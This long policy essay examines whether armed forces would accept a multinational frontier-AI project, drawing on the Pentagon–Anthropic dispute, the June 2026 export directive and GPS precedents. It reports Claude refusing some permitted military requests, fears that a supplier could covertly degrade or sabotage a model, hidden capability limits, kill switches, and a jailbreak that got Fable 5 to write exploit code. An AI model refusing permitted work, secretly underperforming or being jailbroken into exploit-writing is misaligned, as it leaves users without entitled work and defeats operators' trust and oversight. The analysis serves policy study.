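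In March the US Army announced Project ARIA, an early-stage effort meant to produce AI that works when communications fail. Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that Ukraine had shown how to build AI into autonomous drone operations and adapt it during battle, and that the United States was still learning. Much of what Ukraine has achieved probably has little to do with who controls frontier models, since a country can build and improve such drones without training one.

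Frontier AI comes closer to weapons through the software that contractors write and use. The Air Force's July letters demanded that all software for weapons and control systems be free of Anthropic products, which suggests it wasn't sure that it already was. A weapon already in service would mostly keep working if its maker lost access to a model. But engineers would take longer to develop the next version, which matters in a war like Ukraine's, where both sides keep adapting.

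The New York Times reports that American agencies have spent billions of dollars on AI, partly to develop weapons that need less human control and partly to check that a hostile AI could not break into military networks or crack nuclear codes. Golden Dome, Trump's plan for a space-based missile shield, also depends on AI. Spending on AI is a poor measure of how much agencies depend on frontier models, since image recognition, tracking and other narrow systems can also be expensive.

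### Staff work

To answer a question from a superior, a staff officer looks up the regulations and earlier papers, drafts a reply and revises it when colleagues object. A language model can do the searching and write a first draft in minutes. Pentagon staff can use models from several companies for such work through GenAI.mil. Stanley also described efforts to use AI in logistics and a pilot scheme to speed up defence contracting.

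MeriTalk reports that, by his account, the whole department had "maybe 80,000" AI users before GenAI.mil, and as many as 2 million people now use the platform each week. That would be a 25-fold increase, and 2 million is about two thirds of the staff for whom Hegseth intended it. The two numbers may not be directly comparable, because the first is a rough total and the second is an upper figure for weekly use.

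User counts are a poor measure of military value. A clerk who asks one question about leave adds as much to the total as an analyst who works with a model all day. Managers also have reasons to push the number up. Hegseth's memo makes measures of usage and mission impact the main basis for deciding which AI tools to fund, and exercises that do not use AI meaningfully face a budget review. One official told Vincent that everyone on the team must run each piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in, partly to force people to learn.

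Another official, who pays for Claude privately, warned against overselling. The official claimed to get as much done in 20 minutes at home as in four hours on government systems, where GenAI.mil did not allow agents and was not connected to the official's inbox. Access evidently varied, since a Pentagon task force was training sailors in Hawaii to build AI agents in July. But if a twelvefold difference is close to typical, most of the possible gain had not yet reached the people in Stanley's 2 million.

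Staff work is also the easiest of these uses to replace. An office that loses one model can switch to another on the same platform, and staff can still write memos without AI. Losing every frontier model would slow the Pentagon down, but mainly in work where an extra day seldom decides a battle. Wartime logistics is the most likely exception.

### China and other states

Public evidence about the People's Liberation Army is thin, and most of it comes from Americans. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, has found that DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models are openly available, is part of the army's effort to modernise its healthcare system, a very different use from targeting or cyberattack. The Cipher Brief, which reports the finding, also describes Chinese work on autonomous drones and swarms, which may rely mainly on narrow AI. In February the Pentagon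 added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of Chinese military companies. The listing reflects American officials' view of the firms' ties to the army but does not establish how the army uses their models.

Perez points out that China also has models that its developers do not release, so outsiders have a limited view of what its forces could use. China's system of government allows the army to draw civilian AI companies directly into its modernisation. A Chinese supplier would presumably find it much harder than Anthropic did to refuse the military, so the army has a dependable national supply that a joint project could put at risk. Evan Medeiros, a former US National Security Council official, told the New York Times that the Chinese see a gap in capability that may favour the United States, and appear more interested in arms control for AI than for nuclear weapons or missile defence. If he is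 right, they believe that the American armed forces get more from frontier AI than China's do, or soon will.

Britain's intelligence services have access to Mythos through the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, according to the Axios report relayed by The Decoder. Britain has not built a comparable model, and its services presumably keep this access only as long as Anthropic and the US government agree. Some other American allies share intelligence with the United States through Maven, which is also run by an American company. Allied agencies that depend on American systems have less reason than the NSA to resist a joint project.

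### The cost of removing one supplier

On 27 February, the day before the attack on Iran, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to phase out Anthropic within six months. Davies's first memo, dated 6 March, gave commanders 180 days to comply and covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. On 2 April she issued an almost identical memo that moved the deadline from 2 September to 29 September. The Air Force did not issue its own order, which was less than a page long, until 21 May (Breaking Defense, *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1*, 2026).

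On 9 July the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to report all their Anthropic products by 1 August and remove them by 1 September. According to the New York Times, many of the largest military contractors received a letter in mid-July with the same September deadline, and risked losing Pentagon business if they did not comply. Within a month, those contractors learned that they could disregard the instruction for now.

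The reversal could be an admission that removal was costing too much, and some evidence supports this. Software firms subcontract to one another so often that an application's user may not know it relies on Anthropic, and Breaking Defense warned that even compiling an accurate inventory could be complex. The law firm Mayer Brown found that agencies, and sometimes offices within one agency, were sending contractors different demands with different deadlines. Large contractors then wrote their own versions for their suppliers. Mayer Brown's *DoW's Anthropic Ban Goes Live* (2026) advised clients to document extra labour, delays and technical effects, since they might be able to recover the cost from the government.

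But the litigation explains the suspension at least as well. Anthropic was fighting the ban in two courts, and a ruling in its favour could have forced agencies and contractors to undo much of the removal. Hindustan Times reports that the new guidance could also change depending on the outcome. Lockheed Martin, which makes combat aircraft and missiles, said soon after the ban that it expected "minimal impacts" because it did not depend on any single AI supplier for any part of its work. The suspension alone is therefore weak evidence that removal is very disruptive.

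The Pentagon's withdrawal from Anthropic's products is better evidence. On 5 October an official told the BBC that the department had stopped using them. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports the same announcement, which came ten days after a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply-chain risk. Hegseth had allowed six months for the withdrawal, but it took 220 days. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the delay showed such systems are "not just plug and play" and can be painful to remove once an organisation has built them into its work.

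The Pentagon removed Claude under favourable conditions. It set its own timetable and could extend it, Hegseth expected Anthropic to keep supplying the department during the transition, and OpenAI, Google and xAI all had models to offer. The removal still ran more than a month over schedule. An armed force that lost a model overnight would have no transition period, and if a joint project held a monopoly on frontier training, the force would have no rival supplier either.

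Michael draws a similar lesson from the dispute. He wants several models at once because, he says, the leading company can change every month and the Pentagon should not be tied to one that falls behind. He was talking about American companies and was not asked about a joint project, but his reasoning is still a strong objection to the single consortium that Hausenloy and colleagues propose. It is a stronger objection than a general wish to beat China, because it would apply even if every member behaved well. It barely applies to the European laboratory that Petropoulos and colleagues describe, because that would add a supplier.

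### Slow adoption and open models

Armed forces may not yet have much to lose from internationalizing frontier AI if, as The Cipher Brief argues, they take years to absorb it. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official now at the security company Binary Defense, thinks the Pentagon's biggest obstacle is the gap between a prototype and a system that people trust in operations. Closing that gap requires clean data, secure computing, clear lines of authority and connections to older systems that weren't designed to work with AI. The complaints about GenAI.mil are consistent with this account.

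Maven is the main counterexample. The US government and military began using Anthropic's models in 2024, and by early 2026 Claude was being used in a war. On a platform that already held the data and had its users' trust, a language model apparently became important within about two years. Adoption is still growing, and a joint project would take years to negotiate and build, so defence officials would weigh the project against the uses they expect to have by then.

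Open models could replace some of what an armed force would lose, because their developers publish the weights and a military can hold its own copy. For drafting and summarising, a model slightly behind the best would usually be adequate. Estes argues more broadly that once models are "good enough", the advantage passes to whoever deploys them faster and has better operational data.

Open models are an awkward option for the United States, however, because Chinese firms make many of them and Congress has barred the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies from using DeepSeek's. Chinese open models also trail the leading American systems by some months. That gap matters little for drafting a memo, but it could decide whether the NSA finds a flaw in a military network before someone else does. If a treaty stopped all frontier training outside a joint project, armed forces could keep the open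 models they had already copied, but those models would fall further behind with each new model the project produced.

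## Would a military accept outside limits on how it uses a model?

Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business because it would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. These were use restrictions, meaning limits that a supplier or partner sets on what others may do with a model. The dispute reached two courts, where both sides had to produce emails, memos and sworn statements, so it is the best-documented recent case of a military refusing outside limits on AI. Much of the evidence appears in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic. No foreign state took part, so the dispute bears only indirectly on a joint project.

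### How the contract broke down

The Pentagon accepted the restrictions for about two years. From March 2025 it used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, under terms that allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. During this period it granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

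The dispute began when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports Anthropic's account, taken from a court petition, that the Pentagon insisted in September 2025 on having the model for "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up its other restrictions and kept these two. Hegseth's strategy memo of January 2026 then required an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, which left his negotiator, Emil Michael, little room to compromise.

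On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to compel it.

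Amodei refused. On the afternoon of 27 February, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. He signed the formal determination on 3 March, and removal orders followed, including one from the Air Force.

### The Pentagon's argument

Hegseth's public statements were mostly invective, but they contain an argument about accountability. When American forces kill someone or intercept a call, officers and civilian leaders answer for it to courts, Congress and voters. A commander can even be punished for his subordinates' crimes if he should have known about them and failed to prevent them. It seems unfair to hold him responsible for an operation while a company with no responsibility for it decides which lawful methods he may use. Hegseth accused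 Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", and said that such choices belonged to the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives".

This is a good argument about who should decide on the use of force, but it doesn't quite apply to a contract. A supplier that withholds its product for one purpose leaves the commander free to pursue that purpose by other means. The difference between withholding a product and making the commander's decision for him shrinks when he has no other means, and Michael admitted that the Pentagon had been relying on a single model.

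The Pentagon also called the restrictions unnecessary, arguing that legislation and military policy already covered both subjects, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic's request for relief from defence department's advance*. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the department has also said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose. If so, the clause would have constrained it little in practice, at least for now. But the department can change its policies and intentions, and a contract would still have bound it if it did. The two sides were fighting mainly over who would decide about future uses.

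Michael objected to the delay the restrictions could cause. He told the court that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them "in real time" to get an exception to one of the restrictions. An officer with minutes to intercept a missile cannot wait for a company to answer the phone, let alone for its lawyers to agree. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operational decisions beyond the two restrictions, and the call was discussed as a way to relax them.

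Both accounts could be accurate. A flat ban causes no delay, because the officer knows the answer in advance and can plan around it. A ban with exceptions allows more, but he has to ask an outsider for permission when delay could do the most harm. So an armed force might reasonably prefer a strict rule to a flexible one, and Michael's point is a much stronger objection to permission procedures than to limits themselves.

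His most serious claim was that Anthropic might sabotage its own product. In a four-page memo of 2 March, the only analysis behind the designation, he wrote that the company could disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it felt that someone had crossed its red lines. He cited a remark to a software contractor in which an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use, and the evidence doesn't show what the executive was worried about.

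In declarations to Lin's court, Anthropic's chief science officer and its head of public sector explained why the company could not do what Michael feared. Anthropic hands over a finished set of weights, and after that it cannot see the military's prompts, change the model or switch it off. The weights do not change by themselves, and any new version is a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. A monitoring program on Claude Gov scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the program cannot intervene. The government produced no evidence against any of this.

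The government's lawyers then raised a different fear, that Anthropic might secretly build its moral judgements into the next model before delivery. This is harder to dismiss, because nobody can determine a model's dispositions by inspecting its weights, and testers can try only a small fraction of the situations it will meet. But the same is true of every supplier's models, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It said the difference was that it no longer trusted Anthropic. It also said the fear would remain whatever rights the contract gave the Pentagon, so Anthropic could not have removed it by signing.

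### Anthropic's argument

Amodei agreed with the Pentagon that the military makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. In a statement quoted in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*, he said his exceptions "relate to high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making". He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

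He gave different reasons for his two restrictions. His reason for the one on weapons was technical. He said Claude was not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a person involved, and that a mistake could be grave. A manufacturer is well placed to judge where its product fails, but the Pentagon runs its own tests and might reach a different conclusion. A restriction based on the model's current error rate should also end once the model improves.

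Amodei argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that lawmakers did not foresee. An agency might stay within the law and still learn far more about Americans than lawmakers expected. He also feared that Claude would collect more than its user intended. Hegseth's complaint about unelected executives is stronger here, since legislators normally decide whether the law has fallen behind. But they may take years to act, and until then a company can hardly have a duty to sell its product for a use it thinks is wrong. Anthropic said openly that values were involved, and told the court that dropping the limits would erode its founding purpose.

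When Lin first blocked the measures in March, she wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about the chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, thinks she understated the danger. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses of a vital technology. The two positions are partly compatible, because a department that fears such uncertainty can buy elsewhere, as Lin expressly allowed. But Hegseth himself set aside six months for the change, and an army at war may not have that long.

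### What the courts have decided

Hegseth made two designations under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. The law in Lin's case concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or maliciously subvert a national security system. Lin ruled on 27 August that Anthropic did not fit that description. She also held that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. Her reasons included the government's own conduct. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the determination, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote "I think we are very close here."

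The other law is broader and applies to any person, hostile or not, who might deny, disrupt or manipulate the operation of the technology. In April, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend this designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering in how the military obtains AI during a war.

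On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" so that it would not perform tasks the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's noble intentions, but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

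The majority relied on Anthropic's admission that it encodes restrictions into Claude. This seems to contradict the California evidence, in which the limits were purely contractual and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. The likely explanation is that a model can have both kinds of limit. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some requests, and that training remains in the weights wherever the model runs. The ban on surveillance and autonomous weapons was a separate promise by the customer. PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a partisan opinion piece, says the appeal record describes Claude refusing some requests about threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages describing violence. If that is right, the Pentagon had a practical complaint as well as a hypothetical one. The only refusals Lin discusses happened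 at a civilian health agency using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix them.

Under both rulings, the Pentagon may refuse Anthropic's terms and buy from another supplier. Neither court held that Anthropic's limits were unwise. The courts disagree about how far the Pentagon may go in excluding the company. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and bar contractors from using Claude in their work for the department, but the D.C. Circuit's ruling does not extend the ban to the rest of the government.

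Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to reconsider. It argued that the majority had taken a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" and turned it on every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). By 20 November the full court had not decided whether to hear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects that it will because it has overturned rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, but three cases are few to base a prediction on.

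### From a supplier's terms to a treaty

A military could hardly find a less threatening source of limits than Anthropic. It was an American company with a security clearance, it could not see how the Pentagon used its model, and it could enforce its terms only by suing or withholding the next version. The Pentagon said it had no plans to do either of the things Anthropic prohibited, but it still refused the limits, even though this meant removing a model it was using in a war. A foreign partner with votes, inspectors or a kill switch would ask for much more, and Hegseth's complaint about unelected executives would apply at least as well to officials appointed by another country. No Pentagon official drew this comparison during the dispute, but it seems safe for any limit that partners could impose or change after a project had begun.

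A limit that the United States had accepted by treaty would be different. The demand for "all lawful uses" allows for legal limits on the military, and under the US Constitution a ratified treaty is part of the law. If the United States ratified a treaty requiring a person to approve every attack on a human target, the Pentagon could obey it and still use its models for every lawful purpose. The argument from accountability would also be much weaker, because an elected president would have negotiated the rule, two thirds of the Senate would have consented to it, and American commanders would apply it themselves.

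Armed forces already accept some outside limits on their weapons. The United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, admitted international inspectors and finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2023. It has also accepted a 1995 protocol against lasers designed to blind people permanently, which still allows lasers for measuring distances and guiding weapons. The protocol is a fairly close parallel to Anthropic's terms because it forbids one use of a versatile technology and permits the rest. But the United States has stayed out of the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines, partly because it wanted to keep mines for the defence of South Korea. These cases suggest that a military will accept a ban on a weapon it can do without. Militaries can no longer do without frontier AI as a whole, and they may not be able to do without autonomous weapons either, given the money that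 American agencies are spending on them.

A joint project would also need more than a fixed list of forbidden uses. Under MacAskill's plan, members would vote on whether to deploy each new model. Such a vote looks more like the telephone call that Michael objected to than like a treaty rule, even if it takes place months before any operation. Foreign leaders would have access to kill switches for the data centres, so they could disable a model, which Anthropic turned out to be unable to do. A multinational staff would also train the model to refuse certain requests. On the D.C. Circuit's reading, an American official could call this training a supply-chain risk regardless of the staff's motives, unless Congress exempted the project.

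The Anthropic case is limited evidence of what militaries in general would accept. If Lin is right that the administration wanted to make an example of a critic, the episode shows more about how the administration treats criticism than about what limits armed forces can tolerate. The Pentagon had worked under the same restrictions without complaint, and Michael thought he was close to a deal even after the designation. The Pentagon also had other suppliers, which the militaries of most middle powers lack. Those militaries may have to take a model on whatever terms its owner sets, and their officers might find a vote in a joint project an improvement.

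The Pentagon would probably most readily accept a treaty that set the forbidden uses in advance and let American officers enforce them on a model they held. Its treaty partners would then, like Anthropic, have a written promise but no way to see whether the Pentagon kept it.

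## What happens if other states can cut off a shared system in a crisis?

When several states control a model, an officer who relies on it could be cut off during a war if another state disagrees with his government and withdraws, blocks or delays access. Emil Michael's warning that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation is perhaps the closest an American official has come to raising this danger, but he was talking about a domestic supplier. European politicians have discussed cut-offs much more since June 2026, when the US government barred all foreigners from two of Anthropic's models. But they worry about being cut off by the American government, and a joint project might reduce that risk.

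### Four ways to lose a shared model

Most simply, a partner can order the data centre to stop serving a country, or its leader can use a kill switch. If the country reaches the model through someone else's servers, its staff lose access within minutes and notice immediately. They can then switch to another model or older methods, if they have kept either.

Delay can do similar damage even if no one refuses. Suppose an army uses the shared model to sort intercepted messages, and an enemy learns to mislead it by planting false ones. Engineers retrain the model in three days, but the members take three weeks to approve the new version, and until then the army has to use a model that the enemy can fool. Alliances sometimes move this slowly. In early 2003 France, Germany and Belgium held up NATO's planning to defend Turkey for about a month, because they thought it would look like preparation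 for war with Iraq. NATO eventually approved the planning in a committee on which France did not sit.

In covert degradation, the model keeps answering but its answers get worse. Whoever runs the servers could send one country's requests to a weaker model, or train the main model to do badly at certain tasks. When the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 block a request, the system already passes it to an older model. It notifies the user, who might otherwise never find out. Anthropic had also put hidden limits on what Fable 5 could do. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the company withdrew them after AI researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage".

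An army could check whether the host had secretly degraded the model by running the same private test questions every day and comparing the results. It would probably catch a large drop but could miss a small one, because a model's answers normally vary, and a host that recognised the tests could answer those properly. An army that holds the weights can detect degradation much more easily, because it can check that the file still matches the version it tested. For targeting or intelligence analysis, covert degradation could be worse than refusal, because officers would keep trusting the reports.

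The last danger is the physical loss of data centres abroad. A host government could seize them, an enemy could bomb them, or someone could cut the cables that connect them. Half the computing power in MacAskill's plan would be outside the United States, and two of the possible hosts, Japan and South Korea, are within range of Chinese and North Korean missiles. The model would survive the bombing of one site if another site had a copy, but fewer people could use it at once, and the members would have to decide whose work came first.

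Hosting a system abroad can also protect it. Ukraine moved government data to data centres abroad in 2022 so that Russian missiles could not destroy it. A small country that expects an invasion might prefer to run its model on an ally's territory, provided it trusts the ally.

### Who could block what under MacAskill's rules

Under the plan MacAskill wrote for Forethought, deploying a model requires two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the nine founding members. Six founders must therefore agree, so any four can block a deployment, even by abstaining. The Five Eyes countries would be one founder short of the six needed, and the four chip-supply countries could together block a deployment.

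Votes depend on equity. The United States holds 52% and the other eight founders hold 15% between them. Another 10% is for all countries in good standing, meaning those that respect the limit on training, and non-founding members can buy the remaining 23% in stages. If all the equity carries votes and every non-founder opposes the motion, the United States needs another 14.7 points from its partners to reach the required 66.7%. With all eight on its side, it reaches 67%. If they hold equal shares of just under 1.9% each, losing one lowers the total to about 65%, so any single partner, such as New Zealand, could defeat the motion.

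But not all the equity would carry votes, because MacAskill's plan lets companies buy non-voting shares. The result depends heavily on who buys the 23%, as the table shows. The table assumes that the 10% for countries in good standing carries votes, though the plan is not entirely clear on this.

| Holders of the 23% | US share of the votes | Extra equity the US needs on its side |
|---|---|---|
| Countries only | 52% | 14.7 points |
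| Half countries, half companies | 58.8% | 7 points |
| Companies only, or not yet sold | 67.5% | None |

In the last case, the United States could win the vote alone. This might well happen in the project's early years, before other countries had bought in. It would still need five other founders to agree, but the draft treaty in MacAskill's appendix omits this requirement. That is probably an oversight, since his summary says the rules for major decisions should meaningfully constrain American power. If a real treaty also omitted the requirement, the partners could have no veto.

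MacAskill's list of major decisions does not include withdrawing a model already in service, so withdrawal would presumably count as an ordinary decision, which Washington could make without its partners' consent. On this reading, a deployed model would also stay in service without further votes, and the partners could not vote to take it away from American troops during a battle.

Founders could still use the kill switches, but the plan does not specify how many must act together. If one is enough, Canada alone could shut down a model that it would have needed three allies to block at the vote. The shutdown would also affect its own forces and every other member. That is a strong reason to hesitate, but a weaker one for a country that has stayed out of the war.

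Unlocking the encrypted weights would take six founders, so the United States would again need five others. The plan also leaves open how often the weights would have to be unlocked. If operators unlock them only once, when they install a model, a later quarrel might make little difference. If they have to do it at every restart, a power failure in wartime could leave American officers waiting for permission from five foreign governments. A defence ministry would have better grounds for objecting to the kill switches and to repeated unlocking than to the deployment vote, which members could normally hold long before a war.

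### The American directive of June 2026

The United States showed in June 2026 how quickly a government can cut off a frontier model. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was on general sale, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners. There were about 50 of these partner organisations, according to Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*.

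On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States" from both models, including the company's own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). In its letter, the government cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards.

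Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic repeated the tests, less capable models, including some from other companies, found the same flaws and produced the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the problem look small, and there was little public evidence to support the government. But a government that suspects a model is helping attackers may reasonably want to stop access before it investigates.

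The directive took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Any control aimed at one group may cut off everyone if the operators cannot tell users apart. In a joint project, a measure against one member could shut out the others unless engineers had already built separate access for each.

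The controls lasted 18 days. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day but was still working with the government to widen access to Mythos 5 among its American and foreign partners. Going by Stanley's estimate for the Iran operations, an army that relied on the models could have gone the whole 18 days without starting to replace them.

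Fable 5 was also slightly different when it returned. Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops more harmless requests during routine programming. According to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*, Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks". A foreign ministry that used the model had no part in that agreement but had to accept the changes.

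Changing supplier might not have solved the problem either. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Having two competing suppliers offers little protection against a cut-off when one government can restrict both.

The directive made no exception for allies, so in June 2026 a British official had no better claim to Mythos 5 than a citizen of any other foreign country. Washington had favored allies before. *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty* (Frazier, 2025) explains that the Biden administration's last rule on chip exports gave 18 countries, including Britain, France and Germany, more or less unrestricted access to American chips and capped sales to most others.

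### How Britain, France and the EU responded

The public responses came mostly from politicians and technology officials, so they are only indirect evidence of what armed forces thought. On 14 June, European Commission technology spokesman Thomas Regnier agreed that the new models raised serious security concerns, but said emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners". Bertuzzi (2026), in *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, adds that the Commission saw the episode as another sign that Europe needed more of its own technology.

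The European Commission had held that view before the directive. Its communication on the subject, *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026), is dated 3 June. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty*, Brussels already feared the White House might cut off critical services, and the directive reinforced its impression that the United States was unreliable.

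French officials wanted independence and better access at the same time. Anne Le Hénanff, the minister responsible for AI, said on 15 June that the suspension would allow Europe to reduce its technological dependence, according to RTL's *L'IA ce n'est pas le Far West* (2026). *Dependence Day?*, a note published the same day by the French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, called the suspension the "materialisation" of the kill switch that Europeans had been warning about. President Emmanuel Macron then took the matter to the G7 summit in Evian. According to WOKV, he told reporters that he had forcefully urged the United States not to keep cutting-edge AI to itself.

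At the G7 summit, Macron led talks on giving foreigners access through "trusted partners", according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026). *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (Stargardter, 2026) reports that he expected progress within weeks and that the G7 leaders promised closer coordination on frontier AI. Being on a list of trusted partners would have spared France the June cut-off, but the United States would presumably still have decided who stayed on the list.

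The British government was more restrained. In a debate on 16 June, published as the House of Lords' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Baroness Kidron asked whether dependence on American companies had become a critical national security vulnerability. The minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, replied that Britain's AI Security Institute had tested both models before release and that the government was in touch with Washington. She declined to discuss American decisions on export controls. Another peer defended the directive as an urgent response to a security flaw, with no hidden agenda, and pointed out that it had cut off Americans too.

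Instead of a national frontier model, Lloyd wanted Britain to gain leverage by supplying technologies "that no one else can do without", with £1.1 billion going to AI hardware. Leverage cannot stop another country from cutting off a model, but it gives that country something to lose. MacAskill similarly suggests that chip-producing countries could threaten to withhold equipment if the United States kept them out of the project. Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, would have gone further and trained a British model. He put the cost in the millions of pounds, so the model would presumably be far smaller than those Washington had just withdrawn.

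*US foreign access ban on Anthropic models* (Rieger, 2026) reports that the Canadian government had gained access to Mythos earlier the same month. The government may have kept that access if it had only the older preview version, because the directive applied only to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Canadian commentators still took the episode as proof that middle powers need guaranteed access to foreign models. A founder's vote in a joint project would be one form of guarantee, although neither the Commission nor the French and British governments asked for one in these statements.

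### Ukraine and satellite navigation

The June directive was apparently a safety measure, and Washington lifted it once Anthropic had added a filter. A government can also cut off an ally to change that ally's policy. In early March 2025, after President Trump and President Volodymyr Zelensky quarrelled in public, the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine. John Ratcliffe, the CIA director, confirmed the pause on 5 March. An American agency also suspended Ukraine's access to a service supplying commercial satellite images. Trump's envoy, Keith Kellogg, said openly that the pause had got the Ukrainians' attention. On 11 March Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, and the United States agreed to resume sharing intelligence immediately.

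In those few days, Russian troops retook much of the territory that Ukraine still held in Russia's Kursk region. The loss of American intelligence may have helped them, but it is hard to tell how much, because they had been advancing there for some time and were already attacking the Ukrainian supply road with drones. France said it was still sharing its own intelligence with Ukraine, but it could not replace everything the United States had been providing.

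For an ally, this is a more worrying precedent than the June directive. To gain an advantage in negotiations, the United States withheld help that Ukraine was using in a war for its survival. It never had to deny that it was helping Ukraine or break a treaty that guaranteed access. A joint project with binding rules would make such a pause harder, but under MacAskill's rules Washington could still withdraw a deployed model by an ordinary vote.

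Satellite navigation shows how states react to the possibility of a cut-off. The United States owns GPS, and until May 2000 its military deliberately and openly made the civilian signal less accurate, with errors of up to about 100 metres. The European Commission proposed a European system, Galileo, in 1999, while this policy was still in force. President Clinton ended the policy in 2000, but the EU's transport ministers still approved Galileo two years later, so better accuracy had evidently not resolved concerns about American control.

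Supporters wanted Galileo partly for control, but they also expected it to bring work for European industry and a share of a growing market. The EU presented it as a civilian programme. The Pentagon worried that Galileo's signals would interfere with a new military GPS signal. In 2004 Washington accepted the rival system, and the two sides agreed on frequencies that would let the United States deny Galileo's open signal to an enemy by jamming it in a war zone without jamming its own military signal.

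China's government approved its satellite navigation system, BeiDou, in 1994, after a Chinese scientist had proposed a navigation system in 1983. The Taiwan Strait crisis of 1996 therefore cannot have started the programme, though it may have made it more urgent. Chinese accounts nonetheless trace BeiDou to that crisis, when the army supposedly lost track of missiles because the United States had interfered with GPS. The United States does not appear to have confirmed this. BeiDou achieved worldwide coverage in 2020.

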